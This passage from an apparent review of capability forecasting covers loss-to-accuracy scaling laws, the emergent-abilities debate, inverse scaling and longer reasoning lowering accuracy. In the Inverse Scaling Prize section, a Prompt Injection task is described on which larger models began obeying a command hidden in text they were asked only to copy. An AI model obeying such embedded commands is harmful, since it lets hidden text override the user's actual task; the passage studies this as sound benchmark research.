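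The shape of a curve can also change between studies that use the same test. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of DataDecide, another project that trained small models on several collections of text. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first project but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The projects used different network designs and question formats, and the first offered fewer answer choices. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, improved as loss fell in the first project but looked trendless in DataDecide, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend. Lourie and colleagues excluded a third test, Social IQa, because the software that Gadre and colleagues used contained a wrong answer key.

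Several of these irregularities come from the measurement rather than the models, so better ways to measure and fit the curves might remove some of the failures. Lourie and colleagues call scaling laws for tasks unreliable "under current practice" and compare the problem to training neural networks, which was difficult at first but became routine as researchers learned how to do it. They also caution that the two projects they used may share biases they did not notice.

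### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which more data or a cleaner answer key would not fix. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's loss on a correct answer becomes a mark of right or wrong. The loss gives the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write next. The scoring software then keeps only the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

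The loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability, but whether the model is marked correct also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, the model is wrong, although its loss is the same in both cases.

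An invented example shows how this can make accuracy fall as models grow. Three increasingly large models are asked for the capital of Australia, and they give these probabilities to the right answer and to the top wrong answer.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Loss on Canberra | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 3.9 | Right |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 1.6 | Wrong |
| Large | 60% | 15% | 0.5 | Right |

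The medium model has learned to favor large Australian cities as answers, which raises both probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues found in real data that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options also tended to rise together as compute grew. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

A study of five model families and twelve benchmarks measured how much predictability each stage of scoring removes. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. Restricting the probabilities to the listed options reduced that share to about 40%. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong marks weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right option, did not restore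 the predictability lost through the restriction.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such effects need not cancel over thousands of questions, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to beating the right answer. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

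Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version of that remedy, replacing the task loss with a measure that includes the wrong options. When they already knew the measure's value for the large model, it predicted accuracy better than the task loss did, with an average error of 2.75% compared with 3.6%. But they could not forecast the measure precisely enough. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy, so a tiny error in forecasting the measure becomes a large error in predicted accuracy. For the smaller target model, switching to the new measure increased the error on MMLU from 0.6 points to 9.0.

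### Forecasting accuracy without loss

If errors grow between the two steps, one solution is to remove the loss step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training runs, the largest of which had 17 billion parameters. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, called the result Q, and fitted:

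−log Q = A/C^α

This closely resembles OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, and it produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants. If α were 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply −log Q by about 0.63. A model that started at 5% would reach 15%, 30%, 47%, 62% and 74% after successive tenfold increases. The gains grow at first and then shrink, although the formula has no break.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times as large. The predictions missed by an average of 2.0 points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on the science test SciQ to 5.6 points on the school mathematics test GSM8K. A more flexible formula with one break, of the kind Caballero and colleagues proposed, missed by 2.5 points on average. In a comparison whose averages match those of five of the multiple-choice tests, the direct formula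 had a relative error of 2.0%, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. The two-step versions often fitted the smaller models better but predicted the larger ones less accurately.

Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two steps into a single formula, its predictions were off by more than 30 points on average. Differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the merged formula's seven constants to 16 finished ladder models. Their target models used at least 80 times the compute of the largest ladder model and far more training tokens per parameter than any of them. Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants, held the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter and extrapolated less than sevenfold. Their result supports direct forecasts for short extrapolations with a fixed training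 recipe, but it does not show which method is better for a much larger model.

Three of the researchers who counted the 46 tasks later helped train a small neural network to forecast accuracy curves, in place of fixed formulas (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). The network learned from 144 DataDecide runs, each with accuracy curves for 66 tasks. For a new run, it predicted accuracy over the last 80% of training from the accuracies in the first 20%, together with the probabilities that the model being trained gave to 256,000 individual tokens of text.

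The network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for logistic curves fitted separately to each task. It was also more accurate than the curves on tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training, and on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, as ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

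Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. But only the network was given early scores from the model whose accuracy was being predicted. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the logistic curve with a network that learned from such accuracy histories, and only about 10% from the individual token probabilities. BoolQ remained hard to predict, with an average error of 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 points from always guessing the task's average score.

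These results show that irregular curves often contain patterns that a logistic formula misses. They do not answer Lourie and colleagues' main concern, because the network forecasts the rest of a training run from its early scores. A developer deciding whether to train a model ten times as large would not yet have any scores from that model.

### When extrapolation has worked

The forecasts cover very different distances, which makes their errors hard to compare directly.

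| Study | Forecast | Target's compute relative to the largest model or latest point used | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Log pass rate on selected coding problems | At least 1,000 times | No figure published |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight separate tasks | About 80 and 200 times | 4 points |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average over 17 tasks | About 24 times | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
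| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve separate tasks | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Later part of a run, 66 tasks | Up to 5 times | 2 points |

Forecasts also become less accurate within a single study as the gap in compute between the small models and the target grows. Bhagia and colleagues' full ladder used 3.2% as much compute as the smaller target and predicted its MMLU score with a relative error of 1.3%. When they cut the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the target's, the error rose to about 12%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that forecasts of pass rates for Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model on one benchmark were useful only when they included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. OpenAI's forecast spanned a larger, thousandfold gap, but only for problems that its small models could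 already solve occasionally.

The successful forecasts also kept the training recipe nearly constant from the small models to the large one. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, accuracy still followed their formula on eight tests of language and general knowledge, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. A curve fitted to models trained on one mixture of data would not have predicted the scores of models trained on the other. Such experiments are therefore less useful for predicting the accuracy of successive commercial models, whose recipes also change.

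Nearly all of the evidence comes from base models, and the models in public tests took far less computation to train than the largest systems. When Bhagia and colleagues extended their ladder to an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters, which took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the prediction errors grew. Forethought's estimate for GPT-4 is about 17 times that amount.

Finally, the small models must already score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs at least 5 points above it, because lower scores were too noisy to fit. Bhagia and colleagues met this problem when they switched to questions where the model saw all the options and had to reply with a letter, and their ladder models could only guess. In the two target models, accuracy stayed at chance, rose rapidly and then grew steadily. The rapid rise came at about the same point in training on every task, which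 suggests that the models were learning to answer by letter rather than suddenly learning each subject. The researchers could forecast the final MMLU scores to within half a point, but only by using the target models' own scores from after the rise, when training was already a quarter to half complete.

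## Whether abilities appear suddenly

If small models all score no better than guessing on a task and a larger model does well, a curve fitted to the small models' scores will not predict the improvement. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often this happens, and about whether the models' abilities really jump or only appear to because of how the tasks are scored.

### The jumps reported in 2022

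Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Accuracy stays near chance until models reach some scale, then rises well above chance. They gathered published results on eight tasks from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new question. The table lists the scale at which accuracy first rose clearly above chance on five of the tasks.

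| Task | Family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Matching words such as "left" to places in a grid of text | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
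| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The other three tasks were unscrambling words, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling and answering questions in Persian. Models began to manage these at about the same sizes as they did simple arithmetic.

Extrapolating from a flat accuracy curve can miss later progress, as it would have on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one solved example. OpenAI suspected the network design or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change, using the usual one-directional design and about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

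The scale at which an ability appears can differ between models. LaMDA needed four or five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the scale required. They also suspected that the way tasks were scored partly explained why abilities seemed to appear suddenly. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, small models' loss on the correct answer was already falling while their accuracy was still near chance. But performance also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose an option, so they considered scoring at best an incomplete explanation.

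### How scoring can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring could account for much more. Their argument for long answers has five premises:

1. A model's loss per token on the task falls smoothly as the model grows.
2. The probability p of getting a token right equals e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly towards 1.
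3. The answer earns a point only if all of its k tokens are right. If mistakes are independent of each other, accuracy is about p^k.
4. The test has a limited number of questions, so a very low accuracy usually shows up as zero.
5. Developers have trained few large models, so the points on the chart are far apart just where accuracy climbs.

For an answer of ten tokens, the third premise gives these results:

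| Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, a model in the first row would score zero about nine times in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent. If they tend to occur in the same answers, accuracy is higher than p^k.

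They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model got some answers right. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts. The test also illustrates the fifth premise, since the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest.

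"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench. Over 92% appeared under two of its 39 metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics. As a more direct test, the paper rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

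Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One family of small networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they earned a point only for getting several characters right together. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not ruling out real jumps.

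The p^k formula also limits how much scoring can explain. Taking logarithms gives −ln(accuracy) = k × loss, the same form as the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to accuracy directly. If the loss on a task follows a power law in compute, a longer answer delays the rise in accuracy but does not make it steeper on a logarithmic scale of compute. For accuracy to rise from 11% to 60%, the loss per token must fall by a factor of 4.4. That would take over 10,000 times the compute at an exponent of about 0.15, which Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gives for average reducible loss, or 19 times at an exponent of 0.5. A steep climb between one model size and the next therefore requires loss on that task to fall much faster than average loss, which scoring does not explain.

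### When the whole answer has to be right

Even a jump that comes from how a test is scored can matter in practice. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that many users and policymakers care about measures that are all or nothing. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run. If a program needs 1,000 correct tokens, a model with a 1% error rate per token would almost never write it correctly. At 0.1% it would succeed 37% of the time, and at 0.01% about 90% of the time. Usefulness can therefore rise much faster than per-token accuracy, though real models can beat these success rates if they check and correct their work.

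Developers can better forecast abilities that seem to appear suddenly by measuring rare successes more finely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which estimates the probability of solving each problem by sampling answers until one passes. This can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 1,000, although an ordinary test would score both at zero. The method needs a way to check answers automatically and enough attempts to produce some successes.

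### Thresholds that remain under smoother scoring

Other researchers looked for jumps that would remain when the metric changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks throughout training. They plotted accuracy against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

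On eight tasks, including HellaSwag, accuracy improved from the start. On the other four, accuracy stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics test GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

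They checked MMLU and C-Eval with two smoother measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but no further than 0.75, which is the score of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. Some of LaMDA's smooth Brier curves could have the same explanation.

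Snell and colleagues also found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA still showed a threshold when they scored models by probability. This is fairly strong evidence that scoring is not the only cause. But Du and colleagues did not check GSM8K with smoother measures, so its threshold might still come from requiring an exact answer. They also found that accuracy rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. For a forecaster, the main problem is the flat stretch before accuracy starts to rise.

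The number 2.2 applies only to their experiment, because losses from different set-ups are not comparable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports the narrower claim that models trained on the same collection of text have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if their designs differ. Researchers can therefore use a forecast of loss to predict when a model will reach a known threshold, but not to find thresholds that are still unknown.

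### Differences between identical training runs

Most scaling charts show one model at each size, which hides the effect of luck. A number called the seed determines each training run's random starting parameters and the random order in which it sees its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs mostly right and others mostly wrong. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose fairly gradually, but the most common accuracy jumped from low to high.

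Suppose, for illustration, that successful training runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Average accuracy then rises smoothly through 22%, 39%, 56% and 73%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 5% or 90%. The researcher's chart has a 54% chance of showing a single jump from 5% to 90%, and a 39% chance of showing accuracy fall at some point as the models grow.

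All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the clusters, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously. One change was abrupt, however. Networks with too few layers never learned to handle longer numbers from any seed, and two clusters appeared as soon as the networks reached a minimum size. That size was well below the one at which most runs succeeded, so a particular run may succeed only at a size much larger than the task requires.

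To test larger models without training each one from scratch, the researchers took Qwen2.5, an open model family, reset its last layers to random values 80 times, and trained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it failed to give a valid choice, and the other scored at least 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter copies all scored around 25% or above. Loss on the questions also split, while ordinary pretraining loss formed a single smooth cluster.

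This part of the evidence is more about learning to answer multiple-choice questions than about learning the subjects, and resetting the last layers is not the same as a full training run. But Baherwani and colleagues' later experiments with complete Pythia runs support the main point, since some small models never acquired abilities that others of the same size did. Nobody knows how much luck affects the largest models, because developers rarely have reason to pay for the same enormous run twice.

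### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast the loss at which models begin to beat chance on a task, using only models that had not reached that threshold. They fine-tuned these models, which here means training them further on examples of a single task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than untuned ones, and more examples moved the threshold further towards weaker models. A forecaster can measure this movement and use it to estimate where the threshold would be with no fine-tuning.

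They described accuracy with a flat line that bends upwards:

accuracy = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

Here L is pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the bend and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. They then fitted E to the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The paper estimates the constants k, α and C by fine-tuning the weak models on different amounts of data. To predict the threshold for an ordinary model, it sets D to the small number of solved examples in the test prompt.

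The researchers used saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to predict the thresholds of larger models in the same family on four tests. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. They then removed the strongest copies to see how early the method would still work. For MMLU, the first model past the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest model needed to predict it. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA, a test of grammar, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. If training compute grows fourfold a year, an estimate that Forethought cites, the lead on MMLU gives about a year's warning.

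The leads are less impressive compared with the allowed error. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost nothing. They put the threshold at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, and estimated that reaching it would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 in loss could change the estimated size by a factor of two or more. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

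Still, this is the most practical method so far for a task on which every available model performs no better than chance. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about abilities that combine many skills, such as working as an agent. They also do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold.

### Abrupt changes inside the network

The most direct evidence of real jumps comes from studies of what happens inside networks during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens a model uses, in 34 models at Anthropic. The researchers looked for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

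This takes two heads in different layers. The first passes information about each token to the one after it, so B's position records that A came before. When A appears again, the second head attends to B's position because of that record and raises B's probability of coming next. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training.

Olsson and colleagues measured how well models used earlier text by comparing their loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference was under 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve showed a bump. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing later mentions of "the Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first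 "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" each time before.

Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump. The researchers also tested the cause by altering models. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, showed the improvement only after a small design change let them form these heads in a single layer. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the ability to learn from earlier text. For large models, the evidence was only correlational and came from just 15 saved copies per training run.

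This jump happens during training, not as models get larger. Every model with at least two layers went through it after about the same number of tokens, which for the large ones was 1% or 2% of the way through training. It shows that a useful ability can form abruptly, but it would not surprise a developer moving from one large model to the next.

Later work has made the timing of such changes more predictable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified network, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied also needed two heads to continue a repeated sequence, one that attended to the previous token and one that copied.

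*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) finds many abrupt improvements that the overall loss hides, as Wang and colleagues did for single tokens. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. For most grammatical rules, the gap between them widened in the same stretch of training that accuracy rose. Different rules improved at different times, while training loss fell smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures in a small model, including word length and vocabulary. These studies mostly cover small models and basic language skills, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for any forecast about advanced abilities.

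### Which jumps remain unexplained

The explanations are compatible, and several can apply to the same chart.

| Explanation | Jumps it covers | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring, small tests and few model sizes | Arithmetic and other answers of several tokens | Jumps in the probability of a single correct token |
| Learning the answer format | Multiple-choice scores that rise once a model can reply with a valid letter | Thresholds on tests without answer options |
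| Luck in training | Jumps and reversals on charts with one run per size | The minimum size below which every run fails |
| A threshold in loss | Exam and mathematics scores that bend at the same loss in models of different sizes | Why the bend is there, and where it would be with other training data |
| A new internal mechanism | Copying, use of earlier text and some grammar | Advanced abilities in large models |

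MMLU is the hardest case to classify. The answer format probably accounts for part of its rise, judging by results from Bhagia and colleagues' models and Zhao and colleagues' small Qwen models. But in Du and colleagues' models, accuracy on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, while accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer and MMLU requires outside knowledge. Training on data that resembles the test can also make the rise appear in smaller models.

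Researchers never directly tested some of the best-known examples of sudden jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, so their experiments left open whether scoring explains the jumps on Word in Context and TruthfulQA. Both tests used fixed answer choices, so long answers cannot have caused the jumps, but other effects of scoring could have. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It added that smoother metrics can show whether a jump is robust, but that researchers still cannot generally tell which jumps in behavior reflect a new mechanism inside the model.

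## Abilities that more computation has improved little or made worse

On some tests, larger models have scored lower than smaller ones, a pattern that researchers call inverse scaling. This can happen because pretraining teaches a model to predict the most likely next token, and for some questions the most likely continuation is a wrong answer. Other abilities improve with scale, but more slowly than average. Researchers found many of these exceptions in models that developers have since replaced, so a forecaster needs to know which exceptions persist in newer models.

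### A contest for tasks that get worse

The best-known examples come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Entrants submitted tasks of at least 300 questions, with results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organizers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with questions that confused only one model family. The models' training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations.

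The organizers also paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and their answers matched the answer key at least 98% of the time. Without this check, a task with a faulty key could have won, since more accurate models would match its wrong answers less often.

The contest attracted 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, and none met the criteria for the second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize.

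| Winning task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes | Memorized text |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different word | Memorized text |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Memorized text |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalize a sentence without obeying a command inside it | Memorized text |
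| Modus Tollens | Recognize a valid logical argument | Imitation of human errors |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | An easier task nearby |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain an added "not" | An easier task nearby |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | An easier task nearby |
| Into the Unknown | Choose which of two facts would help answer a question | An easier task nearby |
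| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a problem whose answer matches most of the examples but not the last one | Misleading examples |

A language model can repeat memorized text instead of following the instructions in a prompt. In one question from the Memo Trap task, the model is told to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". The better a model knows the proverb, the more probability it gives to "fonder". Accuracy on the task fell as models got larger in almost every model family.

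Models can also learn mistakes that people make. A typical Modus Tollens question states that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog, then asks whether it follows that he has no pet. The conclusion does follow, but people often get such arguments wrong, so the training text may contain many examples of the error. In most model families, accuracy fell from nearly 100% in small models to nearly 0% in large ones. But the right answer to every question was "Yes", so the small models' high scores may only reflect a tendency to answer yes.

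NeQA shows how an easier task can get in the way. Its creators took ordinary multiple-choice questions and inserted "not", as in "A beagle is not a type of", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A model that overlooks the "not" will choose "dog". Suppose a model knows the answer to a share a of the original questions and takes account of the "not" in a share q of them. With two options, its expected score is:

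qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

If the model notices the "not" only 10% of the time (q), raising its knowledge (a) from 60% to 90% lowers its score from 42% to 18%. When q is below one half, any gain in knowledge lowers the score. If the model later learns to notice the "not" 90% of the time, its score rises to 82%. This explanation therefore predicts that the decline will end.

The examples in a Hindsight Neglect prompt can mislead a model. Each example describes a bet and labels it a good or bad decision. All the good bets won and all the bad ones lost, so the labels fit two rules, judging a bet by its odds or by its outcome. The two rules give different answers to the final question, and a model that judges by outcome gets it wrong.

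### Declines that reversed

Many of the declines ended. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the eleven prize tasks and found that accuracy on six fell and then rose again as the models grew. With one solved example in the prompt, performance on every task was U-shaped or flat. When the models also wrote out intermediate steps, many of the U-shaped curves turned into steady improvement.

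When accuracy follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, the largest model can still be less accurate than the smallest. On the Modus Tollens and NeQA tasks, Google's PaLM improved at its largest sizes, but the largest version remained less accurate than the smallest. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest.

GPT-4 provided stronger evidence of recovery. McKenzie and colleagues received its results on five tasks. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and did well on Into the Unknown, where every other family had ended below chance. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect. On Memo Trap, however, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute or methods, so these results cannot separate the effect of scale from that of better training. Further training does not always help,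 since on Resisting Correction accuracy fell more steeply with size in some models trained to follow instructions than in base models.

On Prompt Injection, by contrast, the models' loss on the correct continuation improved until about 10²¹ operations and then got worse. Small models could not do the copying task at all, medium-sized ones could, and larger ones started to follow the command hidden in the sentence. Extrapolating from the small models would have wrongly predicted further improvement, just as extrapolating the decline on Hindsight Neglect would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

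Inverse scaling on a particular task is therefore weak evidence about much larger models. The prize tasks are also weak evidence of how common inverse scaling is, because contestants searched for failures and the organizers rejected 88 of the 99 submissions.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger open models did worse than smaller ones. The share of such problems in each benchmark ranged from 3.9% in the science and mathematics part of MMLU to 11.3% in BoolQ. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%.

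Selection probably exaggerates that difference. In any large test, small models will do better on some questions by luck, and a researcher who collects those questions will find that larger models score lower on them. Faulty answer keys, like those in MMLU, can have the same effect. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models all showed the pattern, which makes pure luck less likely but does not rule out faulty keys, since all the models were graded with the same keys. The paper's main claim is that limiting the length of answers reverses the ranking. If that is true, the larger models had the knowledge they needed but answered incorrectly because they wrote too much.

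### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Developers can also spend more compute after training, by letting a model reason longer before it answers. Researchers call this inference compute or test-time compute. Longer reasoning usually raises accuracy, but in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which it lowered accuracy. They tested nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

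The simplest tasks were trivial questions with irrelevant material added to the prompt. For example, a question might be how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities included. The answer was always two. Another version used irrelevant snippets of computer code instead. Each version had 2,500 questions.

The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked for more or less reasoning, for example by setting a limit of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. In the other, they let the model choose how much to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

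| Model | Irrelevant material | Reasoning length | Accuracy with the least reasoning | Accuracy with the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Numbers | Set by the researchers | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Computer code | Set by the researchers | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Numbers, five statements | Chosen by the model | 70% | 30% |

The drop for R1 is the largest but the hardest to interpret. It did not appear when the researchers set the reasoning length, so long reasoning may have been a sign that the model was already confused rather than the cause of its mistakes. The results for Opus 4 are better evidence that extra reasoning lowered accuracy, because its written reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the number questions, and asking it for more reasoning improved its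 accuracy when the prompt contained code.

On a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led several models to replace sensible factors with plausible but wrong ones. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, longer answers also tended to be less accurate, though some models improved when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

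Gema and colleagues had to design new tasks to find these declines. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on four standard arithmetic tests and lowered it only a little on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, so the weaknesses that appear with model size seem to differ from those that appear with reasoning length. The models tested date from 2025, and their developers have since released several generations of successors. The experiment shows that more inference compute can lower accuracy on easy questions, but it gives little reason to expect the same on hard questions, where developers use long reasoning most.

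### Rare facts

More generally, models may be slow to improve at recalling facts that seldom appear in training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the people, places or things in both a question and its answer. For a question about a poet's birthplace, these would be documents naming both the poet and the town. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents.

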